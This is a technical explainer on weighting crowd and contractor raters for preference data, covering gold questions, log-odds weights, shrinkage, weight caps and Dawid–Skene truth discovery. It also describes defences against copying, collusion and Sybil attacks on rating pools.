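# Weighting human raters by their track record when accounts are cheap and answers are correlated

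## What a rater's weight is for, and what can go wrong with it

Rater weighting gives some people's answers more influence than others' when an organisation combines many answers to the same question. A rater is a person or an account that labels items, compares answers or reports facts. The organisation records each rater's past answers and how they turned out, then converts this track record into a weight, a number that multiplies the rater's vote, so that people who have been right more often count for more. The method works well when every account belongs to a different person and people's mistakes are independent of each other, but an organisation cannot assume either condition online.

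### Who rates, and what they produce

Crowd workers are usually the cheapest raters. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an arrangement in which a requester posts small tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers complete them for a reward, and the platform checks the quality. For a human study in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent per comparison of two AI-generated answers. They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier jobs, gave each item to three of them and took the majority's choice. That entry rule is a crude form of weighting, because it gave every worker who met it a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero.

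AI developers also hire contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to pick 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Teams have grown since. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at the chipmaker NVIDIA, for which two outside vendors recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts a smaller contract with such a vendor at about half a million dollars.

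Other raters are unpaid. Volunteers rate fact-checking notes in Community Notes, a programme on the social network X. Visitors to Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

For weighting, these groups differ in how much the organiser knows about the person behind the account. A developer with 40 screened contractors can talk to each of them, while someone running a website with anonymous voters knows little more than that somebody clicked. Paid work falls in between, since a contractor can sell an account to a stranger.

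### Why organisers collect several answers and weight them

A single answer is often wrong, or at least disputable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers found that two labellers comparing the same pair of summaries chose the same one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers' own choice from 72% to 77%. The researchers still collected only one label for most comparisons, so that the same labour would cover more of them. Even on the summaries they had labelled most heavily, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so part of the disagreement comes from the question itself, which limits how much voting can help.

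The mathematics of majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. His result, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance exceeds one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78% of the time, among five 84%, and among nine 90%.

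When raters differ in accuracy, a simple majority can do worse than the best rater alone. For example, five raters might answer a question with two possible answers, with one rater right 90% of the time and the other four each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, their majority is right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the best rater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this trade-off between adding members, which helps cancel out individual mistakes, and lowering the average accuracy by including weaker ones. Either effect can be larger.

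A weighted vote uses all five raters' answers. The standard formula gives the 90% rater about two and a half times the weight of each 70% rater, so the strong rater prevails unless all four others disagree. That is the right rule for these numbers, since four independent raters who all contradict the strong one are better evidence than the strong one alone. The weighted vote is right 92% of the time.

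*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives a more everyday example. A web search for the height of Mount Everest returned several figures. The most common was 29,035 feet, but the survey takes Wikipedia's figure of 29,029 as correct. A majority vote treats every website as equally reliable, so it returns the most common figure. A weighted vote can return the minority's answer, but only if someone has worked out which websites deserve more weight.

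Weighting is also gentler than exclusion, and some evidence suggests that this matters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the resulting model. Even the weakest labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which is better than chance, so their votes still carried information. The experiment counts against excluding raters, but it leaves open whether giving them less weight would have helped.

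In the running example, though, weighting gains less than three percentage points over a simple majority. Mistakes in the set-up can lose several times that much.

### From a label to a trained model

When raters' answers train an AI system, a bad label still affects the system after the vote is over. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each made up of two model answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. The label only compares the two answers. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, and both may be wrong.

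Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these pairs to train a model in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, usually from example answers. They then collect preference pairs and fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers to prompts. Finally, they have the language model write new answers and adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The last step used no human labels, so the raters' mistakes reached it through the reward model.

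The link between labels and scores is a short formula. If r(c) is the score of the chosen answer and r(d) the score of the rejected one, the reward model's probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(c) − r(d))).

Equal scores give a P of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average −log P over all the pairs, so each pair pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's. If the raters chose the wrong answer, training pushes its score up relative to the right one's.

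Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any reward function r, the ideal trained model is the starting model with the probability of each answer multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Read backwards, this relation yields a reward from the two models' probabilities:

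r = β × log(trained probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts r(d) from r(c). The remaining difference goes into the formula for P above, and DPO trains the language model on it directly. An organiser who uses a reward model can test it against trusted judgments before using it to train anything else. DPO has no intermediate model to test, so the accuracy of the labels matters more.

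AI systems now supply many labels that people used to supply. But according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody outside them knows what mix of human and AI labels they use.

### How the running example breaks

Suppose first that the organiser has overestimated one rater's accuracy. The supposed 90% rater is really a 70% rater who got lucky on the gold questions, whose answers the organiser already knows and uses to score raters. Someone who is right 70% of the time gets at least nine out of ten questions right about one time in seven. All five raters are now equally good, and a simple majority would be right 84% of the time. The weighted vote, which gives the lucky rater two and a half votes, is right only 77% of the time.

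If the strong rater is back but three of the four weaker raters copy the fourth, the system's accuracy drops from 92% to 70%. Each weaker rater is still 70% accurate, so their track records look the same as before, but the four always vote together and outvote the strong rater. Statisticians would say that the effective number of raters in this group of four is one, because one independent rater would provide the same information.

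Less copying than this also does damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. If voters who are right 70% of the time on their own copy the leader more than two times in seven, each is more likely to be wrong than right when the leader is wrong. In that case, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

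Common quality checks can reward annotators for copying one another. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five scores per pair, kept the three that agreed most and averaged them. This helps protect against one careless annotator, but if three out of five copied one another, their identical scores would be kept and the two independent scores discarded. The dataset's high agreement (about 0.89, where 1 is perfect) partly results from this filter, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show that the annotators judged independently.

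Finally, one person can gain influence by holding many accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. The five honest raters have about six and a half votes between them, so an attacker with seven accounts, each weighted as a 70% rater, decides every question alone. If the attacker first earns the strong rater's weight on each account, three accounts are enough. An attacker can do this without great skill by answering honestly for a month, and then lie on the one question that matters. An attacker whose account loses its reputation can also abandon it and open another, which is called whitewashing.

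### Five sources of error

Wrong answers have different causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, adding gold questions won't stop an attacker who answers them correctly, and a strict identity check won't help when forty honest contractors all misread the same instruction.

Honest error is the ordinary kind. A rater guesses, gets tired or doesn't know the answer, and different raters make mistakes on different questions. More raters, better weights and clearer questions all help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, used three annotators per answer and rewrote their instructions after several pilot rounds. The share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75% without any weighting of raters. That rise calls for some caution, since instructions can also make people agree by teaching them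 all the same bad habit.

Raters who have never been in contact can still share errors, because they go wrong for the same reason. Standard methods for combining votes assume conditional independence, which means that, given the true answer, one rater's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. Secret ballots don't guarantee this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never influence each other still see the same evidence and often share a training, and these common causes correlate their errors. If the evidence misleads nearly everybody on one question in ten, the crowd will get about that tenth wrong, however many raters it has.

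Lambert lists a taste for flattery and for long answers among the biases that models pick up from raters through preference data. Employers may add biases of their own. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor gave firm verdicts more often than those from the other, who tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect the vendors' training, though the two groups also judged different kinds of prompt. Retesting the same people won't reveal an error they share. Correcting it takes information from outside the group, such as raters with another background or a trusted reference (a set of judgments that the organiser has checked personally). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns that a model that pleases the labellers who trained it may simply have learned to exploit their quirks.

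Copying differs from shared error because one rater's answer directly causes another's. The copier typically wants to save effort and copies good answers along with bad ones. An organiser can hide answers until everyone has voted, or look for raters who make the same unusual mistakes and count them as fewer people. Li and colleagues note that the second method fails when the copied source is good, because there are few shared mistakes to find.

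Collusion is an agreement among several people about what to answer. Colluders can answer honestly on every item except the few they care about, so their records stay clean, and each is a real person who will pass an identity check. It helps to limit how far any group can move a result, however good its members' records are.

A Sybil attack and collusion can produce the same voting patterns, and the term "coordinated raters" covers both. Making accounts harder to get hinders a Sybil attacker more than it hinders colluders, because the attacker only has to open accounts, while colluders have to recruit people.

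An organiser has to address these problems in order, because each step relies on the one before. It first scores raters on gold questions, since every weight needs an estimate of accuracy. Where there is no answer key, it uses truth discovery to estimate the correct answers and the raters' accuracy together, usually with the Dawid–Skene model, which has a table of error rates for each rater. Those estimates assume conditional independence, so the organiser must next find dependent raters, whose mistakes coincide more often than chance, and discount them. A penalised rater can avoid the discount by returning under a new name, so the organiser must make accounts costly. Because some attackers will pay, it must also cap how much a group of accounts can change. Before permanently reducing anyone's weight, it has to distinguish an inaccurate rater from one who merely disagrees. It can then train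 a model on the weighted labels and have coordinated raters attack the whole system to find its weaknesses.

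## Scoring raters on questions with known answers

The most direct way to measure a rater's accuracy is to slip questions with known answers, called gold questions, in among the real ones. A rater's score on the gold questions estimates how often that rater is right on the others. The score doesn't depend on other raters' answers, so it can reveal a mistake even when the whole crowd shares it. But gold questions take time that raters could spend on real ones, and a few dozen answers measure accuracy only roughly.

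### Building and placing gold questions

Someone must first establish the right answers. Experts can label a sample, but *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty, and Task Heterogeneity* points out that good test items can be slow, expensive or impractical to devise in some subjects. The University of Sheffield's language-processing group advises collecting gold questions during a pilot study with volunteers, which also tests the rest of the setup.

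Large platforms want a more automatic method. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units for Use in Crowdsourcing Applications* describes choosing gold questions from items that workers have already answered, based on the workers' answers and accuracy. The system later drops items that are old or too subjective. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues at Microsoft, 2013) also proposes automating the job, but tests the idea only in a simplified model.

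An answer key built from other raters' answers can contain their mistakes. If most raters misread an item and it becomes a gold question, the system will penalise the few who read it correctly. An expert can prevent this by checking each candidate question before it enters the pool, which takes far less work than writing the whole pool from scratch.

Organisers can put gold questions in an entry quiz or hide them among the real work. A quiz keeps out people who can't do the task, but those who pass may try less hard afterwards. Hidden questions at random positions measure ordinary effort, as long as raters can't tell them apart from the rest. The reCAPTCHA test on websites used a very simple version of this, giving each person one known item and one unknown item. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) built *Quizz*, a game-like system that tested what its users knew while collecting new answers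 from them.

Some organisers show raters the gold answers to train them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that this made the boxes workers drew around objects in images 7% more accurate than the baseline. Once a rater has seen the answer to a question, that question can't be used to score them, so the organiser needs separate pools of questions for training and scoring.

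### How many are enough

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many of the questions given to each rater should be gold questions. They studied numerical estimates, such as prices, and assumed that each rater answers a fixed number of items. With too few gold questions, the organiser can't correct for each rater's faults, and with too many, it gets few answers on the items it cares about. If the organiser scores raters on gold questions alone, the best number of gold questions per rater grows with the square root of the total number of items each rater answers.

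For a rater who answers 100 items, their formulas give 9 gold questions when raters differ only in bias (a habit of guessing too high or too low), 12 when they differ only in how erratic they are, and 15 when they differ in both. If raters differ only in bias, using either 1 or 50 gold questions instead of 9 raises the average squared error by about two thirds. An organiser who also learns from how raters answer the real items, as the next section explains, can in theory use fewer gold questions.

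Liu and colleagues tested the rule on football forecasts from 386 people and on 155 students' guesses at the prices of household goods. It predicted the best number of known-answer questions well for the forecasts, but its prediction for the price guesses was somewhat low. The students all tended to guess too low. A few items with known prices revealed this, which comparing the students' answers with one another could not have done.

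The square-root rule is only a rough guide for questions with two options, because the mathematics differs. It also minimises average error over a whole job, so ten gold questions can be the right number for the job but too few to score any one rater accurately.

The Wilson interval, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, shows how little. It contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within z standard errors of what one would expect. For a score s on n questions, its ends are

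(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1−s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. A rater who gets 18 out of 20 right has a score of 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. (The simpler textbook formula gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible.) With 9 out of 10 the interval runs from 60% to 98%, and with 90 out of 100 from 83% to 94%. Halving its width takes roughly four times as many questions.

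### From accuracy to weight

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, that are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A rater with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is correct and 1 − p if B is correct. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same ratio. If the raters err independently, the organiser can combine their votes by applying each rater's ratio in turn.

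Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each rater then has the weight

w = ln(p/(1−p)),

and the organiser picks the option whose supporters have the larger total weight. For every possible pattern of votes this rule chooses the more probable answer, so no other rule can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, established the result.

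The formula gives a weight of 2.20 to a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70%, 0.41 at 60% and 0 at 50%, where the rater is only guessing. The group in the previous section had one 90% rater and four 70% raters. If the 90% rater chooses A and the other four choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (3/7)⁴, or about 0.3, so A has a 23% chance of being right. If one of the four switches to A, that chance rises to 62%.

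The rule needs adjusting when one option is correct more often than the other. If A is the correct answer to 80% of questions, the organiser should add ln 4, or 1.39, to A's total. The rule can also fail when a rater's accuracy depends on which option is correct. Someone who calls every statement true will score 90% on a gold set in which 90% of the statements are true, and the formula will give their votes a weight of 2.20 even though those votes carry no information. A set with equal numbers of true and false statements reveals this habit because the rater scores only 50%.

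A rater whose accuracy is below 50% gets a negative weight, so the organiser should treat their vote for A as evidence for B. This is correct for a rater who is honestly but consistently mistaken. But a malicious rater with a negative weight can start answering correctly, and each correct answer will then push the result the wrong way. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, therefore recommend giving such raters a weight of zero.

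### Shrinking a score towards the average

The organiser knows a rater's score but not p. For the rater who scored 18 out of 20, the interval from 70% to 97% gives a weight between 0.84 and 3.55, so the rater could count for as much as one 70% rater or outvote four of them together. A perfect score is worse because the weight, ln(1/0), is infinite, and the rater would win every vote.

Shrinkage deals with this by moving each score towards the group average, and it moves short records further than long ones. The usual method starts from a Beta distribution, a curve that describes how accuracy varies across raters. It has two parameters, α and β, which act like right and wrong answers that every rater had before starting. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, proved that if this curve is accurate, the best weight for a rater with k right answers out of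 m is

w = ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)).

Suppose raters' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The matching Beta distribution has α = 14 and β = 6, so every rater starts with the equivalent of 14 right answers out of 20. A rater who then gets 18 out of 20 right has a combined record of 32 out of 40. The estimated accuracy is 80% and the weight is ln(32/8), or 1.39, instead of the 2.20 given by the raw record. A rater with 180 out of 200 right gets an estimate of 88% and a weight of 2.01, because a longer record needs less correction. A perfect 20 out of 20 gives a weight of 1.73. A rater with no record gets 0.85, which is too high on a site where anyone can open an account, so the organiser of such a site should estimate α and β from the records of new accounts.

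Shrinkage would have prevented the lucky 70% rater in the previous section from lowering the group's accuracy from 84% to 77%. With the Beta distribution above, a rater who gets nine of ten gold questions right receives a weight of 1.19. The lucky rater would need a weight of at least 1.69 to change any decision, because they and one ally would have to outvote the other three. The group therefore decides as a simple majority would, and its accuracy stays at 84%.

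This caution lowers the group's accuracy when the rater really is that good. With a weight of 1.19, a true 90% rater can't change a decision either, so the group is right 89% of the time instead of 92%. That loss of under three percentage points is still smaller than the seven points lost by overrating the lucky rater. Bai and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in numerical tests with four raters, and suggest that errors about highly rated people matter more because those people decide more votes. They haven't proved that this holds in general.

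### How much estimated weights lose

Small errors in a rater's weight often don't change any decisions. In the five-rater example, any estimate of the strong rater's accuracy between 85% and 96% leads to the same decisions as the true 90%, because the same combinations of raters win. Bai and colleagues describe the accuracy of the weighted vote as a staircase, which stays flat until a weight changes enough to flip the result of some vote.

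They also proved two results about estimates that are right on average, meaning that raters with an estimate of 80% are, taken together, right 80% of the time. First, the organiser's own calculation of how often the weighted vote will be right is correct on average. Second, the vote can't do much worse than it would if the organiser knew every rater's true accuracy. If every true accuracy in the running example lies within five percentage points of its estimate, their bound keeps the loss below four points.

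Raw gold scores don't meet the condition. In the shrinkage example, people who score 18 out of 20 are right 80% of the time on average, because many of the high scorers were lucky. An organiser who uses the raw 90% will overestimate both the raters and its own results. Shrunk scores meet the condition if the Beta distribution describes the raters well.

Guarantees without such a distribution require a lot of data. Berend and Kontorovich calculated how many gold questions are enough to bring every weight computed from raw scores close to its ideal value with a chosen probability. For the five raters above, keeping all the weights within 0.5 of their ideal values with 95% probability takes about 5,400 questions for the strong rater and 1,800 for each of the others. These are worst-case figures. A normal approximation suggests about 170 questions for the strong rater alone, but few organisers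 have even that many for each person.

Their simulations are more encouraging. They compared three weights for groups of five: the log-odds of the raw score, the shrunk weight, and the raw score minus one half, a cautious rule that never gives anyone an extreme weight. In an experiment with fixed accuracies, chosen to include a standout rater, the shrunk weight did best on very short records, and the raw log-odds took the lead at about 13 gold questions per person. When they drew the accuracies at random from the distribution used for shrinking, the shrunk weight did best at every record length. The raw log-odds needed about 60 questions on average to overtake the cautious rule.

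All these results also assume that raters err independently, which no number of gold questions can ensure.

### Capping one rater's weight

A rater with a long, excellent record can still get a very large weight. At 99% accuracy the formula gives 4.60, and at 99.9% it gives 6.91, enough to outvote eight 70% raters who all disagree with that rater. Shrinkage does little to reduce such a weight after thousands of correct answers. An organiser may also cap the weight, for example at 2.20, so that nobody counts as better than 90% accurate and any three 70% raters who agree can outvote the best one.

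The cap reduces accuracy only slightly while a rater's record is accurate. If a rater who is right 99% of the time joins four who are right 70% of the time, the first rater decides every question alone without the cap, and the group is right 99% of the time. With the cap, the group is right 98.4% of the time. If the first rater then sells the account to someone who guesses, accuracy falls to 50% without the cap and 62% with it. A simple majority of the same five would be right 78% of the time, so the organiser still has to notice the change and lower the account's weight. A cap on each account also doesn't limit the total weight of a person who holds ten accounts.

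### When gold scores mislead

Gold questions are often easier than the real work, because organisers tend to choose items with a clear answer. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing* models a rater's chance of being able to solve an item as a function of the gap between the rater's skill and the item's difficulty, and assumes that raters who can't solve an item guess. On questions with two options, a rater who can solve 80% of the gold items and guesses the rest will score 90%. If the same rater can solve only 20% of the real items, their accuracy on those is 60%, and their weight should be 0.41 instead of 2.20. Easy gold questions also fail to catch a dishonest rater who answers easy items correctly and lies on the hard ones. The remedy is to draw candidates for the gold set at random from the real work and pay experts to settle the difficult ones, even though those cost the most.

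A rater who checks grammar well may know nothing about medicine, and an overall score doesn't show the difference. Separate scores for each subject are fairer but much noisier. Splitting 20 gold questions among four subjects leaves five in each, and even a rater who answers all five correctly has an interval that starts at 57%. The organiser can also use shrinkage here to reduce the noise, by moving each subject score towards the rater's own overall score.

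A rater's accuracy also changes as they learn, get bored or start rushing. Suppose a rater gets 190 of the first 200 gold questions right, then becomes careless and gets 30 of the next 50. Their accuracy is 88% over all 250 questions, for a weight of 1.99, but only 60% over the last 50, for a weight of 0.41. Giving older answers less influence makes the score reflect such changes sooner, but it also widens the interval because the score is effectively based on fewer answers.

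Raters who share notes can learn to recognise gold questions, especially when a small pool is reused. Someone with a true accuracy of 60% who recognises half the gold questions will score 80% on them, which raises their log-odds weight from 0.41 to 1.39. Organisers can keep the pool large, replace items regularly and compare each rater's results on old and new gold questions. A rater who does much better on the old ones has probably seen them before.

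### What approval rates measure

Some organisers skip gold questions and use the record that a platform already keeps. *RCTD* (Jin, Gong and colleagues, 2024) explains that a worker's approval rate on Amazon Mechanical Turk is the share of past tasks that requesters approved. Many requesters were paying for answers because they had no answer key, so they could approve work without knowing whether it was correct.

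Approval rates run high partly because requesters approve work they aren't satisfied with, which Jin and colleagues attribute to pressure from platforms, fear of retaliation and reluctance to harm a worker's job prospects. New workers on Mechanical Turk also start with a rate of 100%. High approval rates can hide large differences in accuracy. If requesters approved all correct answers and nine out of ten wrong ones, a worker with 90% accuracy would have an approval rate of 99%, one with 70% accuracy would have 97%, and one who guessed every answer on two-option tasks would have 95%, which meets the common minimum for entry.

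Jin and colleagues correct for short records by using the lower end of the Wilson interval. At the 95% level, a worker with 9 approvals out of 10 gets 60%, one with 90 out of 100 gets 83%, and one with 180 out of 200 gets 85%. This corrects for luck but not for inflated rates, so they discard the numbers and keep only the ranking, treating workers with nearly equal rates as one group. Their system estimates workers' weights in other ways and uses the ranking to keep those weights roughly in line with workers' reputations. They report that it beat existing methods on four real datasets under Sybil attack.

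Ranking workers by approval rate corrects for inflated rates only if the inflation affects all workers equally. A mediocre worker with lenient customers can rank above a good one with strict customers. An organiser with no gold questions can use approval rates to decide whom to try first, but shouldn't put them into the log-odds formula, where a 99% approval rate would get a weight of 4.60.

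## Estimating accuracy when no answers are known

Gold questions cost money, and some tasks have no answer key. In either case, an organiser can use truth discovery, which needs only the raters' answers. This method gives more weight to raters who are right more often, and treats an answer as more likely to be right when the raters who chose it carry more weight. Because each estimate depends on the other, a computer can start from a rough guess and alternate between scoring the raters and estimating the answers until the results stop changing.

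Li and colleagues give an example in which three sources state the birthplaces of six politicians. Two say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and one says Hawaii, so a majority vote gets it wrong. On the four other politicians with a majority answer, the Hawaii source agreed with the majority every time, while the other two agreed three times and once. This record can give the Hawaii source enough weight to outvote the other two on Obama. The method works because raters who know the answer agree with each other, while those who don't tend to make different mistakes.

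The simplest version scores each rater by agreement with the majority, then repeats the vote once with those scores as weights. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* describes this rule, called Wawa, as a modest improvement on majority voting. Most other methods repeat the scoring and weighted voting several times.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). In the paper's example, a group of anaesthetists judged whether patients were fit for an anaesthetic, and nobody knew the correct judgments.

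The model gives each rater an error table. Each row stands for one possible correct answer and shows how often the rater gives each answer when that one is correct. For example, a rater might call 80% of true claims true and 20% false, but 30% of false claims true and 70% false. A single accuracy figure would not show that this rater is more accurate on true claims than on false ones.

Write e_r(a | k) for the probability that rater r answers a when the correct answer is k, and π(k) for the share of items whose correct answer is k. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to all the answers the organiser has collected:

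L = ∏ over items [ Σ over k of π(k) × ∏ over raters e_r(a | k) ].

The sum covers every option because the correct answer is unknown. Multiplying the raters' probabilities assumes that their answers are independent of one another given the correct answer. The best estimates are the tables and shares that maximize L, but no simple formula gives them directly.

Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the error tables fixed and works out the probability of each answer to each item:

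q(k) = π(k) × ∏ over raters e_r(a | k), rescaled so that the probabilities for each item sum to one.

The M-step holds these probabilities fixed and recalculates the tables by counting. If an item has a 75% chance of being a yes, it counts as three quarters of a yes item and one quarter of a no item. Each new π(k) is the average of q(k) over all items. No round can lower the likelihood, but the process can stop at a local maximum instead of the global one.

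### One round by hand

Suppose four raters answer five yes-or-no questions. For each question, the share of yes votes is the first guess at the probability that the correct answer is yes.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | First guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 100% |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | 25% |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | 25% |
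| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | 50% |

The first guesses add up to 2.75 yes items and 2.25 no items, so π(yes) is 55%. Rater 1 said yes to items 1 and 2, which together count as 1.75 yes items and 0.25 no items. The estimate is therefore that Rater 1 says yes to 1.75/2.75, or 64%, of yes items and to 0.25/2.25, or 11%, of no items. The same calculation for everyone gives these error tables:

| Rater | Says yes when the answer is yes | Says yes when the answer is no |
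|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 11% |
| 2 | 82% | 33% |
| 3 | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The E-step now updates the estimate for item 5, where the vote was tied. The odds of yes start at 55 to 45, or 1.22. Rater 1's no multiplies them by 0.36/0.89, Rater 2's yes by 0.82/0.33, and Rater 3's no by 0.64/1. Rater 4's yes multiplies them by 1/1, which changes nothing. The resulting odds are 0.78, or a 44% chance of yes. Item 2 rises from 75% to 92%, while items 3 and 4 fall from 25% to 8%.

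A second round lowers item 5 to 35%, and further rounds take it towards zero. The model settles on yes, yes, no, no, no, and rates Rater 1 as perfect. It correctly gives Rater 4 no weight and breaks the tie sensibly, but five items are too few to justify near-certainty about any answer or rater.

The zero in Rater 3's row is also a problem, because it makes any yes from Rater 3 conclusive even though Rater 3 has said yes only once. The usual remedy, as with short gold records, is to add a few imaginary answers to each table before counting. LFC, an extension of Dawid–Skene, does this.

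### What the main alternatives change

A simpler model gives each rater a single accuracy and spreads their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With four options, a full error table has twelve free numbers per rater and the simpler model has one, so it needs far fewer answers from each rater. But it can't represent someone who spots differences easily and often misses matches.

Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, which also accounts for the difficulty of each item. The chance of a correct answer to a two-option question is 1/(1 + e^(−dq)), where q is the rater's ability and d is how easy the item is. A rater with q = 2 is right 88% of the time when d = 1, but only 60% when d = 0.2. Difficulty matters because hard items make many raters answer wrongly at once, which breaks Dawid–Skene's independence assumption. But GLAD has to estimate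 an extra number for each item, often from only three or four answers.

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, coded the answers to two-option questions as +1 and −1 and passed messages between raters and items. An item's message to a rater is the sum of the other raters' answers to it, each multiplied by the current reliability score of the rater who gave it. A rater's message to an item is that reliability score, calculated as the sum of their answers to other items, each multiplied by the message from that item. Both sums leave out the rater's answer to the item in question, so that no answer helps to confirm itself. The theory assumes that the organiser assigns items to raters at random and gives each rater the same number, but on real platforms most workers answer a few items and a few workers answer very many.

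EM can give poor results if it starts from a bad guess, so some researchers use a spectral method to find a better one. For each pair of items, this method counts the raters who gave both items the same answer and subtracts the number who gave them different answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) shows that if everyone answers every item, the expected result is +κ when the two correct answers match and −κ when they differ. κ is the sum of (2p − 1)² over the raters, where p is a rater's accuracy. The main pattern in the resulting grid, its top eigenvector, splits the items into two groups. For the earlier group of one 90% rater and four 70% raters, κ is 1.28, and half of that comes from the 90% rater.

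For numerical answers, the CRH method chooses estimated true values and rater weights to minimize the total weighted distance between the answers and those values. To prevent all the weights from being zero, it requires the sum of e^(−w) over the raters to equal one, where w is a rater's weight. Each rater's weight is then ln(total error of all raters / that rater's error). If three raters account for 10%, 30% and 60% of the total error, their weights are 2.30, 1.20 and 0.51. If they guess an item's price as 100, 110 and 130, respectively, the weighted average is 107, while the plain average is 113. The method uses a weighted average when it measures distance by squared differences. With absolute differences, the estimate is a weighted median, which one wild guess affects much less.

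This method can also rely entirely on one person. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) applies a close variant to answers from three workers who judged whether six pairs of product names referred to the same thing. The final weights are about 0, 0.29 and 16.09, so the third worker's answers decide every result. That worker was right about all six pairs, but the method would have assigned the same weight if those answers had been wrong.

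Other methods also look at the items themselves. One approach, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, trains a classifier inside the EM algorithm. The classifier's prediction for each item replaces the fixed share π(k), so an obviously positive review starts with a high probability of being positive before anyone votes. CROWDLAB, introduced by Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller in 2022 and included in the open-source library cleanlab, trains an ordinary classifier separately, using the current consensus labels. It then averages the classifier's predictions for items left out of training with the raters' votes. Raters get more weight if they agree with other raters, and the classifier gets more if it agrees with the majority. The classifier helps most when an item has only one or two labels. But if most raters share a mistake, the classifier can learn it from their labels and then appear to confirm it.

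### When the answers can be recovered

It may seem odd that accuracy can be worked out without any correct answers, but three raters are enough to show how. Suppose each has a single accuracy and answers two-option questions independently of the others. Let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which Raters 1 and 2 agree, minus one. It equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and the same holds for the other pairs, so

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

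If Rater 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 70%, Rater 1 agrees with each of them on 66% of items, and the others agree with each other on 58%. The formula gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16, or 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so Rater 1's accuracy is 90%.

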